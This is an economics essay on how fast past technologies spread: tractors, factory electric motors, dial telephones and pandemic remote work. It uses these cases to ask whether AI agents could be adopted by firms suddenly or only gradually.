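Tractors spread through American farming between 1910 and 1960, and the working-paper version of *Frictionless technology diffusion* puts their adoption time at more than 50 years. Economists long regarded this as too slow. After inflation, an average tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers adopted tractors much faster in the later period. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't. If that is right, half of the worthwhile adoption had yet to happen, which is a large overhang.

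Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri reached a different conclusion in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. They built a model in which farmers can rent any machine, animal or piece of land, and choose the most profitable combination each year. All the farmers in the model can get credit, know about tractors and have no attachment to horses. They then fed the model the actual history of prices, wages and interest rates, along with their own estimates of tractor quality.

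The model closely reproduced the slow spread of tractors, which was slow partly because early tractors were much worse than later ones. By the paper's index, tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the price was about the same in 1950 as in 1920. Early tractors could plough a field but couldn't drive between rows of growing corn without crushing it, so a corn farmer who bought one still needed horses.

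The other reason was wages. Farming with horses takes a lot of labour, so whether a tractor is worth buying depends on what labour costs. Farm wages barely moved between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level in the model, farms had about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s than they actually did. Holding tractor quality at its 1910 level produced a much larger shortfall.

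This shows that the delay can be explained without obstacles to adoption, though there may still have been some. Some of the model's parameters were chosen so that it matched the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so the real test is how well it fits the years in between. Prices and wages were also smoothed over five years, which the paper acknowledges partly stands in for adjustment costs, which the model leaves out.

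Even so, the tractor suggests that a long lag in adoption doesn't always mean there is an overhang. A farmer who kept his horses in 1925 may have known about tractors and correctly decided that they weren't yet worth buying. The same may be true of a firm that doesn't use AI agents in 2026.

### Waiting for a better model

Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, argued in 1976 that people who expect a technology to keep improving have good reason to put off buying it, even if it is already worth using. A slowdown in progress can therefore speed up adoption.

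Manuelli and Seshadri's model contains a version of this effect, because a tractor loses value faster when better or cheaper ones are on the way. Leaving out fuel and repairs, the cost of owning a machine for a year is

cost = p × [1 + r − (1 − δ)(1 − g)]

where p is the purchase price, r the interest rate, δ the share of its value that the machine loses to wear, and g the yearly fall in the price of an equally good new machine.

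Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and loses 10 percent of its value a year to wear. With interest at 5 percent and steady prices, owning it for a year costs $1,500. If the price of an equally good new machine falls by 30 percent a year, owning it costs $4,200. A firm that would save $3,000 a year with the machine should buy in the first case and wait in the second. If the price suddenly stopped falling, every firm in this position would want to buy at once.

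Most firms rent AI models by the month or pay for each use, so they lose little when a better one comes out. But they can lose the money they spent fitting a model into their software and retraining their staff. A firm has a reason not to pay consultants to install this year's agents if it expects next year's to install themselves.

A plateau in AI capability could also trigger a sudden catch-up, because firms that had been waiting for better models would start building around what exists. Most versions of the overhang argument overlook this and expect the trigger to be a leap in capability. The more set-up work carries over from one model to the next, the weaker the effect would be, because a firm that can swap models without redoing its integration has little reason to wait.

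### How AI compares

Hybrid corn spread unusually quickly. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study of 21 innovations that took an average of 15 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and another of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years. Heavy equipment tends to spread slowly. Diesel locomotives took 25 years and steam locomotives 54, and steelmakers took more than 20 years to switch to the basic oxygen furnace, a faster way of turning iron into steel.

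The broadest evidence covers whole countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. Unlike the 10–90 time, this lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and the technology may then take decades more to spread within it. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer digital and energy technologies, for a total of 31, and put the average lag at 41 years.

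Both studies found that newer technologies arrive sooner, and countries also catch up with one another faster than they used to. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that gaps between countries in their use of a technology shrank by about 4 percent a year on average, a rate that would halve them in about 17 years. The gaps shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If late starters follow the leaders more closely, the worldwide curve becomes steeper even when no single country moves faster, just as the US corn curve would have been steeper if Georgia had started in 1937.

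Generative AI has spread faster still, at least in number of users. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run national surveys of its use in the US since 2024. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 percent of adults under 65 had used it by August of that year, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer after three. The published study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, gives 45 percent for late 2024 and finds that generative AI spread faster at work than the personal computer had, counting from the first mass-market product in each case. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that use had reached 62 percent by May 2026.

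The 10–90 time for generative AI depends on where its use levels off, which nobody knows yet. If the ceiling is 70 percent of adults, use had almost completed the 10–90 rise by May 2026, at most three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. If everyone ends up using it, and use follows the logistic curve that passes through the figures for August 2024 and May 2026, it will reach 90 percent in late 2029, making the 10–90 time up to seven years. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not come from identical surveys.

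| Technology | What counts as adoption | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, fastest Minnesota district | Share of corn land | 3.2 years |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Share of corn land | 4.3 years |
| Hybrid corn, Georgia | Share of corn land | 8.8 years |
| Hybrid corn, Tennessee | Share of corn land | 12.9 years |
| Hybrid corn, whole US | Share of corn land | At most about 20 years |
| Average of 21 innovations | Varies | 15 years |
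| Most of 265 innovations | Varies | 15 to 30 years |
| Basic oxygen furnace | Steel production | Over 20 years |
| Diesel locomotive | Use by railways | 25 years |
| Steam locomotive | Use by railways | 54 years |
| Tractor, US | Use on farms | No exact figure; adoption took more than 50 years |
| Personal computer, US | Any use | No figure; 20 percent of people after three years |
| Internet, US | Any use | No figure; 20 percent of people after two years |
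| Generative AI, US | Any use | About 3 to 7 years, depending on the ceiling |

The technologies in the table that spread fastest worked with what people already had. Farmers could sow hybrid seed on the same land as before, and anyone with a phone can open a chatbot for free. A locomotive or a steel furnace is a large investment that replaces another large investment, and owners often wait for the old one to wear out. AI agents in a business probably fall in between, since they need no new factory but do need access to records and someone to check their work.

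### Famous technologies and light users

Comparisons like these can mislead because researchers mostly study technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018), for example, uses data on 25 "major technologies" of the past 200 years. Such a list would leave out a technology that reached a tenth of its expected users and then stalled, or a fad that spread within two years and vanished. The averages therefore show how long a technology takes to spread if it becomes important, but not how likely a given use of AI is to spread at all.

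The choice of technology and starting date also leaves room for cherry-picking. American farmers adopted tractors more slowly than Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn in the same decades, so people can find a precedent for either a fast or a slow transition. The polling firm Verasight, in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, calculates that AI has spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones did in the 1990s. But people had to buy a television or a phone, whereas most already owned the device they first used to access a chatbot.

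The other mistake is to treat first use as full use. Griliches noted in 1960 that almost no farmer planted hybrids on all his corn land the first time he tried them, and most began with a small part. Some seed salesmen encouraged this by giving farmers enough seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids would therefore have been well above the share of corn land planted with them.

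The corn figures in the table are for land, so they allow for this. The AI figures include anyone who uses it, however little. In late 2024, 27 percent of US workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10 percent had used it every workday. Stanford's figures for 2026 show a similar pattern: nearly nine in ten users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. The closest equivalent to the share of corn land would be the share of working hours in which people use AI. Narayanan's slides put that at 0.5 to 3.5 percent before agents became common, so by that measure AI is still near the bottom of its curve.

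Decades can pass between trying a technology and relying on it. Comin and Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, after long delays in the past, but that the gap in how intensively they are used has grown. By their estimate, changes in these two patterns account for 80 percent of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that a technology's spread no longer followed a logistic curve once they measured how much people used it. A smooth S-curve of AI users is therefore a poor guide to how the amount of work done with AI will grow. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) begins to measure how workers use AI in their jobs, which should be a better guide.

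## Factory electrification, 1880 to 1930

American manufacturers first ran machinery on electricity in about 1883, but their productivity did not start growing quickly until the 1920s. Economists often cite this case when they argue that a technology can spread for decades with little visible effect and then raise productivity quickly. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in 1990, when he compared the dynamo with the computer to explain why national productivity had hardly risen even though offices had filled up with computers.

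### Shafts, belts and motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. The engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped until someone repaired it.

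The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. From the 1890s, many switched to "group drive", with several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. Managers could then switch off a group they didn't need, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving reduced those costs by less than 1 percent.

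"Unit drive" gave every machine its own motor. It required much more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as group drive, but it got rid of the shafts. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and cranes could carry loads through the space the belts had filled. New factories could be lighter, because their roofs no longer held up heavy shafting, and many had a single storey, so that work moved through them in a line. In 1901 an engineering professor collected manufacturers' reports and found that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same machines and workers. (These were enthusiasts' reports, so they are probably on the high side.)

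An owner who put an electric motor into an old mill saved a little on coal. Most of the larger gain depended on moving the machines, and often on a different building.

### Steady adoption, sudden productivity

Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899 and 78 percent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) finds that adoption levelled off at about that point. With the 1929 share as the ceiling, adoption took roughly 25 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final level.

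Devine's figures also show how loosely adoption and productivity moved together:

| Decade | Electric share of machine drive | Output per worker-hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | Under 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

The electric share rose by 20 to 28 percentage points in each decade, but productivity surged only in the 1920s. The spread of motors alone would have given no warning of this. Factories changed how they used motors that decade, when unit drive became the most common arrangement. Surveys that count firms with an AI subscription similarly miss changes in how firms use AI.

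*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital together. Its growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. Such a broad acceleration points to causes that affected all of manufacturing, not to a few lucky inventions.

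### Why the 1920s?

One cause was cheaper electricity. In 1909 most factory motors ran on power that manufacturers generated themselves. By 1919 most ran on power from utilities, whose large central stations and longer transmission lines had brought prices down. Small manufacturers that could not afford a generator could now buy electricity.

The age of existing factories also affected the timing of electrification. David and Wright attribute much of the earlier delay to factories that still worked well enough with steam or water power, so replacing them would have lost money. In the 1920s investment boom, manufacturers built many new factories and could design them around unit drive.

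Labour also became much more expensive. More than a million immigrants a year arrived in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. This suited electrified plants, where one unreliable worker could disrupt a continuous flow of production.

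Higher wages could make many owners rebuild at about the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old factory spends $60 on labour and $40 on everything else to make a batch of goods. A new electric factory would spend $40 on labour, $40 on everything else and $25 on paying off the building. The old factory is cheaper, at $100 against $105, so its owner should keep it. If wages rise by half, the old factory costs $130 a batch and the new one $125, so rebuilding saves money. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so it would probably have chosen the electric design even at the old wages.

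### The cotton mills of North Carolina

Most of this evidence comes from national totals, because the original factory returns from the US manufacturing census have not survived for these years. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) fills part of the gap with state reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926.

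Damron compared how mills that electrified changed with how other mills changed over the same years. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent, but did not significantly change the number of workers. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water produced hardly any more. This second comparison is weaker, because better-run mills may have been more likely to electrify fully, but it fits the view that old equipment limited the gains.

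Workers benefited unevenly. Pay rose by 3 to 5 percent for the best-paid men and women in a mill but did not change for the worst-paid, probably in part because better-organised mills needed fewer people to carry materials. Among the 1,140 factories in other industries that Damron could follow between 1915 and 1920, those that electrified raised output per worker by about 25 percent and average wages by about 17 percent, though some of the wage increase may reflect a change in whom they employed.

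New mills adopted electricity before older ones did. After 1915, the great majority of new mills opened with electric power. Some of the exceptions were in old factories that their owners had bought, or in towns where no other mill had electricity. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

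### Was unused potential released?

The popular account, that factories had a store of unused potential and released it in the 1920s, is partly true. Engineers had been describing the advantages of unit drive for twenty years, and some manufacturers probably missed out on gains they could have had. Damron found that corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, mainly because they had more capital, which suggests that others wanted to electrify but couldn't raise the money. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering free of charge, probably because some owners didn't know how to use a motor.

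But much of the potential was not yet worth using, so it was not a deployment overhang in the strict sense. The owner in the example was right to keep the old factory until wages rose. Some of the necessary machinery was also missing. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their product line to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

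It is also unclear how much of the surge came from electricity. Damron cites studies that credit electricity with a quarter to a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. His own results suggest that simply switching to electricity explains much less. If a factory gained 9 percent by switching, and another quarter of all factory power went electric during the decade, the switch would have added about 2 percent to productivity. Manufacturing productivity rose by 76 percent, by the estimates David and Wright use. Cotton may have been an unusually poor case, but even the 25 percent gain in output per worker in other industries would add only about 6 percent. The rest must have come from new factories, old ones that already had motors and reorganised around them, or something other than electricity.

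In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) reject the claim that spillovers from electricity, meaning gains beyond the direct return on electrical equipment, drove US productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. They also find that productivity fell in many industries between 1909 and 1919, perhaps because of the war, and that the industries with the sharpest slowdowns rebounded strongly in the 1920s. Goldman Sachs warns in *What the booms in electricity and internet show about AI* that the return to a peacetime economy complicates any comparison with AI. But a rebound can't explain all of the growth in the 1920s, because David and Wright found that output per hour grew by 5.1 percent a year in that decade, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, before America entered the war.

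Even if the whole surge had been a release of unused potential, it would be a poor precedent for a release within months, because it lasted ten years and needed cheap power, high wages and plentiful investment at the same time.

Britain is a better precedent for a fast catch-up. It was slow to develop large power networks, but it built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright think it moved quickly because it could copy a finished technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. But productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. They suggest American firms benefited from having more experience of coping with high wages and more workers who had been to high school and were easy to train in new routines.

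### The personal computer and the J-curve

David and Wright saw a similar pattern in the personal computer. Offices in the 1980s added PCs to their mainframes and often used them as simple terminals, much as factories had attached motors to existing shafts. Reports looked better and managers had more spreadsheets, but the organisation of work changed little. Computers also show that a rapid fall in price doesn't guarantee rapid adoption. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, yet the technology spread more slowly. One reason they suggest is that buyers had an incentive to wait for cheaper machines.

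In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated how long investment in computers and communications equipment took to raise an industry's productivity growth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that the investment slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points. According to Zhao (2026), in *The lag from innovation to productivity boom*, a Chinese account of the same research, this is the effect of raising such investment by one percentage point of an industry's capital stock.

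Peng's main explanation is that equipment was the smaller part of the cost. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, about two thirds of it in software and databases and the rest in reorganising work. Spending on reorganisation did not pick up until the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the PC went on sale. The industries that eventually gained most were the ones that had invested most in redesigning work, not the earliest adopters.

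Economists call this dip and rise a productivity J-curve, and it comes partly from how statisticians measure productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that national accounts record little of firms' investment in new processes and skills. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the firm has produced something valuable. If the new procedures then let the 100 workers produce 115 units, measured productivity jumps by 28 percent in one year. The statistics understate growth while the firm is investing and overstate it when the investment pays off. A sudden rise in measured productivity could therefore follow years of gradual reorganisation.

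The J-curve makes weak early results for AI hard to interpret. In October 2026 the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the big technology companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. This finding is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but also with spending that never pays off.

If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the PC's arrival in 1981, Peng's timing puts the first clear gains in about 2030 and the peak in about 2034. David and Wright warned against this kind of forecast. They thought history could show why it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but could not predict when, or even whether, a surge would come.

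### Could AI agents skip the rebuilding stage?

Firms would benefit from AI agents sooner than they did from motors or PCs if they could get most of the value without reorganising. Whether they can depends on what causes the delays in their work. If an insurance claim takes three weeks because clerks need that long to read the files, an agent that reads them in a minute removes the delay. But if the claim is mostly waiting for four people's approval, the agent saves an hour of reading and the customer still waits almost three weeks. To shorten that wait, the insurer would have to decide which approvals it could drop, much as factories had to move their machines to get the full benefit of electric motors.

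AI agents might also do some of the rebuilding, as supporters of rapid diffusion argue. This could save much of the $1.70, since most of it went to software and databases. Agents would help less with decisions about who is responsible for mistakes or whose department closes, which are often the slow part.

Peng, in Zhao's summary, gives two other reasons why AI could be quicker than the PC. The cost of using AI is falling faster than PC prices did, and a firm can benefit from AI even if its customers and suppliers don't use it, whereas email was of little use until other people had it. But she finds that investment in AI hardware is growing faster than computer investment did at the same stage, while spending on reorganising work seems to be growing more slowly. Official statistics may miss some of that spending, or firms may need less of it this time. If neither is true, firms are mostly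 still adding AI to their old ways of working, as factories first attached electric motors to their existing shafts.

New factories had no old shafts to replace, and new firms designed around AI agents would likewise have no old processes to rebuild. If such firms could take customers from established ones within a year or two, the economy could skip much of the rebuilding even though few existing firms had changed. North Carolina's mills took customers from New England's in this way, but over decades. A new insurer, for example, would still need a licence, capital and customers willing to leave their current insurer.

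## The automation of telephone exchanges, 1920 to 1940 and after

A town's telephone exchange switched from operators to machines in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, whereas factories took years to change over to electric motors. Most of the town's jobs for young operators disappeared with the switch. But AT&T, which ran most American telephones, took almost sixty years to convert all its exchanges, and nearly three decades into the conversion it employed more operators than ever.

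### From switchboard to dial

When a customer picked up the telephone in 1920, a lamp lit up on a switchboard at the exchange. An operator asked whom the customer wanted to reach and usually passed the request to a second operator, who plugged in a wire to complete the connection. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times and the second 800 to 1,000. The first operator also timed the calls and wrote the tickets for billing.

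AT&T was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. About nine in ten operators were white, American-born women, most of them aged 25 or under. About 4 percent of young working women from that background were operators. Many operators stayed only a year or two, so perhaps one in seven of the women from that background born around 1900 held the job at some point.

With a dial telephone, callers made their own connections. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches until the circuit was complete. The telephone company needed two to three years to prepare for the change to dial service, because it had to get a regulator's approval, install the machinery, hand out new telephones, print new directories and teach people to dial. On the night of the change, technicians cut the wires to the switchboards and connected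 them to the machines, so the event became known as a cutover. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually changed all at once, and larger ones changed one exchange at a time.

### Operator jobs after a cutover

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured how cutovers to dial service affected women's employment. They dated the cutovers from AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers nearly always announced when to start dialling. Their data cover nearly 3,000 cities, 332 of which had a first cutover by 1940. Using full census records from 1910 to 1940, they compared changes in women's employment in cities that had switched with changes in cities of similar size that hadn't. Most of their results come from the 2,845 smaller cities, of which 261 switched.

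This comparison would be misleading if AT&T had chosen cities where young women could easily find other work. But population predicted cutovers far better than anything else the study measured, and young women's employment had been changing similarly in both groups of cities. Some of the timing looks almost accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

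After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The census takes place only every ten years, so it can't be used to track monthly changes in any one city, but the drop had already happened in cities that had switched less than two years before a census. About 2 percent of all jobs for young, white, American-born women in these cities disappeared. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and they tended to be older and more experienced.

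### Women who already had the job

Most women changed their surname when they married, so it is hard to find the same woman in two censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach old records to their family trees. If a user had linked a woman's 1920 census entry to her 1930 entry under her married name, the researchers could use that link. They traced about 27,000 operators this way and compared them with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

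Operators whose city had a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. This drop is much smaller than the fall in jobs because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Operators over 25 had been the most likely to stay, and they lost the most, becoming about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all.

Women who still worked after a cutover were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of former operators in cities without one. They were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. These figures use the typical pay for each occupation in 1940, so they exclude any pay cut within an occupation.

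A 1933 US Women's Bureau report, cited in the study, followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, in places such as shops, offices and factories. The other 27, about a third, had no reported job.

The long preparation probably spared many other operators from dismissal. According to AT&T's internal memos, turnover was up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent operators two years before a cutover would have only 36 of every 100 left when it happened. Companies used temporary staff to keep the switchboards running in the last months.

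### Women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after a cutover did better. The share of them working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job didn't fall measurably. The margin of error is about 0.8 points, so the share with any job could still have fallen by as much as the share working as operators. Their wages didn't clearly fall either, although the wage data are too rough to exclude a change of 10 percent.

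Most of the replacement jobs were in restaurants and offices. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Teenagers were more likely to end up in restaurants, which paid less than operator jobs. Women in their early twenties more often found office jobs with similar pay.

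The new secretarial jobs were mostly in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that such employers may have already wanted these workers but couldn't compete with the telephone company for them. They found little sign that better telephone service created the jobs. Telephone charges usually went up after a cutover, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

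Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities, where the main employers hired mostly men. In the cities hit hardest at the start of the Depression, young women's employment fell after a cutover, and it fell more where the local slump was worse. So the good result for later cohorts depended on other employers being ready to hire.

That condition may be harder to meet with AI. Dial telephones automated operators' work but not typing, so typing was a safe alternative for someone who would otherwise have become an operator. An AI agent that can answer a firm's calls can probably also write its letters and keep its records.

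### Sudden in each city, gradual in the country

The national figures show very little of this.

| Year | AT&T telephones on dial | Operators in the telephone industry | Of these, young, white, American-born women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost none | 135,000 | 92,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 108,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 42,000 |

In the 1920s AT&T converted about a third of its telephones to dial, yet the number of operators rose by a third because Americans were making many more calls. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an online history of engineering, puts the peak number of operators at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. Someone who followed only the national total would have concluded that dial telephones weren't replacing operators.

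Between 1930 and 1940 the total number of operators fell by 16 percent, but the number of young women working as operators fell by about 60 percent. Dial wasn't the only cause, since more girls were staying at school. Still, the drop suggests that a similar change from AI would show up first in the hiring of young people by employers that have adopted it, and only later, if at all, in the total number of jobs.

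A logistic curve fitted to the 1930 and 1940 figures implies that dial's national share took about 38 years to rise from 10% to 90%. In a typical small city, the same rise took minutes. The national rise was gradual because cities switched on different dates, just as hybrid corn took much longer to spread across the US than within Iowa. If AT&T had switched every city in the same year, operators everywhere would have been looking for typing jobs at once, and more of them would probably have left the labour force.

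### Why AT&T took so long

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical switching in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was sending his calls to her husband, a competing undertaker. AT&T installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

Automation was slow in the first thirty years partly because early machines were no cheaper or better than operators. Feigenbaum and Gross emphasise another reason, which is that almost everything else in the business relied on an operator handling the call. Without operators, AT&T needed new ways to time calls and to help people who had the wrong number. Customers in large cities also asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and nobody could enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T eventually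 put letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the name.

A simple model in the paper shows how such connections can block automation. Let s be the saving from automating one task, and m the extra cost when a machine does one of two connected tasks and a person does the other. Automating only one of them is a mistake whenever

m > s

even if the machine itself is free.

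Suppose connecting a call and billing for it costs 85 cents when people do both. A machine for connecting calls saves 10 cents, but billing clerks then have to do 15 cents' worth of extra work to find out who called whom, so the cost rises to 90 cents. Automating billing as well saves another 10 cents and removes the extra work, which brings the cost down to 65 cents. The company should therefore automate both tasks or neither. If a dozen tasks are connected like this, the company may wait a long time until the whole conversion is worth paying for, then change everything together. Connections between tasks can thus delay automation and also make it more abrupt.

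The next sixty years had more to do with the size of cities. A network with Q customers has

Q(Q − 1) / 2

possible connections. With 45,000 customers, that is just over a billion. With 2,000, it is about two million, so a network with 22 times as many customers has about 500 times as many possible connections. This made operators disproportionately expensive in big cities, and the machines paid off there first. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500. Smaller places followed as they grew and the machines improved.

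The Depression and a wartime copper shortage also slowed installation, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider both too brief to explain the delay. American regulation doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since Britain's state-run telephone service closed its last manual exchange 64 years after opening its first automatic one, and Australia's took 79 years.

In a small town that still had operators in 1935, dial would usually not yet have paid for itself, so most of the unused potential in this case was not a deployment overhang. The 14 years between Lawrence and Lowell are harder to explain this way, so there was probably some overhang as well.

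### Would AI spread in the same way?

Several things that spread the cutovers over decades don't apply to AI software. About two dozen regional companies within AT&T decided separately when to convert each exchange. AT&T's factories had to build the equipment, crews had to install it in one building after another, and the company had to pay for all this before it saved anything. An AI developer can offer a new agent to every customer on the same day, and customers can pay for it as they use it. Small firms don't have to grow big enough to justify the cost of developing the agent, because the developer spreads that cost over all its customers. The supply of chips would still limit total use at any one time.

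Workers also might not get two or three years' notice. An insurer that finds in March that an AI agent can handle its claims could start cutting jobs that summer, before many clerks have left voluntarily.

The effect of competition is harder to judge. AT&T had few rivals in most cities, and competitors can push one another to adopt a technology. But Feigenbaum and Gross think competition would probably have slowed the adoption of dial, because each company would have had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of the equipment. Firms that rent their software have less of this problem.

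The main reason to expect a slower change is that tasks within each firm still depend on one another. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in 2022 that this could explain why AI had spread quickly in narrow uses, such as detecting financial fraud, and slowly in complex ones, such as drug discovery. Feigenbaum and Gross cite their argument and see AT&T as an example of the same problem. Today's agents may weaken the argument. Strowger's machine couldn't work the operator's switchboard, so everything around the operator had to change. An agent that reads the same emails and uses the same software as a clerk can take over one of the clerk's tasks with less disruption to the others. In the model's terms, m is smaller but not zero, because someone still has to check the agent's work and handle the cases it can't.

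AT&T also worked out most of the necessary changes once and then repeated them in hundreds of cities. Firms adopting AI differ from one another much more than AT&T's city exchanges did. If every insurer has to reorganise its own records and approval rules, some will finish years before others, and the national adoption curve will again look smooth.

The change could be more sudden where many firms use the same software. Suppose most small insurers processed claims with one of three programs, and the maker of one added a reliable agent to it. The software company would have done most of the preparation, as AT&T did for its customers, and perhaps a third of these insurers could switch within months. Each would still have to decide who is responsible when the agent wrongly refuses a claim.

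## Remote work, telehealth and online shopping in the 2020 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic made offices, clinics and shoppers across the United States change their habits within the same few weeks, whereas AT&T's cities had switched to dial telephones one at a time over almost sixty years. Video calls, remote medical appointments and online shops had existed for years, so the pandemic is the clearest recent test of how fast people can take up a mature technology they had used only lightly.

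### How far use jumped and fell back

*The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) estimates that Americans worked 7.2 percent of their full paid days at home in 2019 and 61.5 percent in May 2020. The share had dropped to 28 percent by mid-2023 and was still about 26 percent in July 2026 (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *SWAA September 2026 Updates*). At the pace of growth before the pandemic, the lasting part of the rise would have taken almost 40 years.

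The peak is somewhat exaggerated because hotels and restaurants had shed so many staff by May 2020 that office workers made up an unusually large share of the people still working (Wolf Street, *RTO Has Stalled, There’s Been Hardly any Reduction in WFH*, 2025). AEI, a Washington think tank, objects that the figures from before 2020 come from a different survey. But the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers both periods, shows a similar lasting change. *Remote Work and City Structure* (Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg, 2025) adjusts its figures for changes in the workforce and finds that 2.6 percent of workers worked from home in 2019, 15 percent in 2021 and 11 percent in 2023. These levels are lower, probably because people who split their week between home and office tend to report how they travel on office days, but both sources show a roughly fourfold rise.

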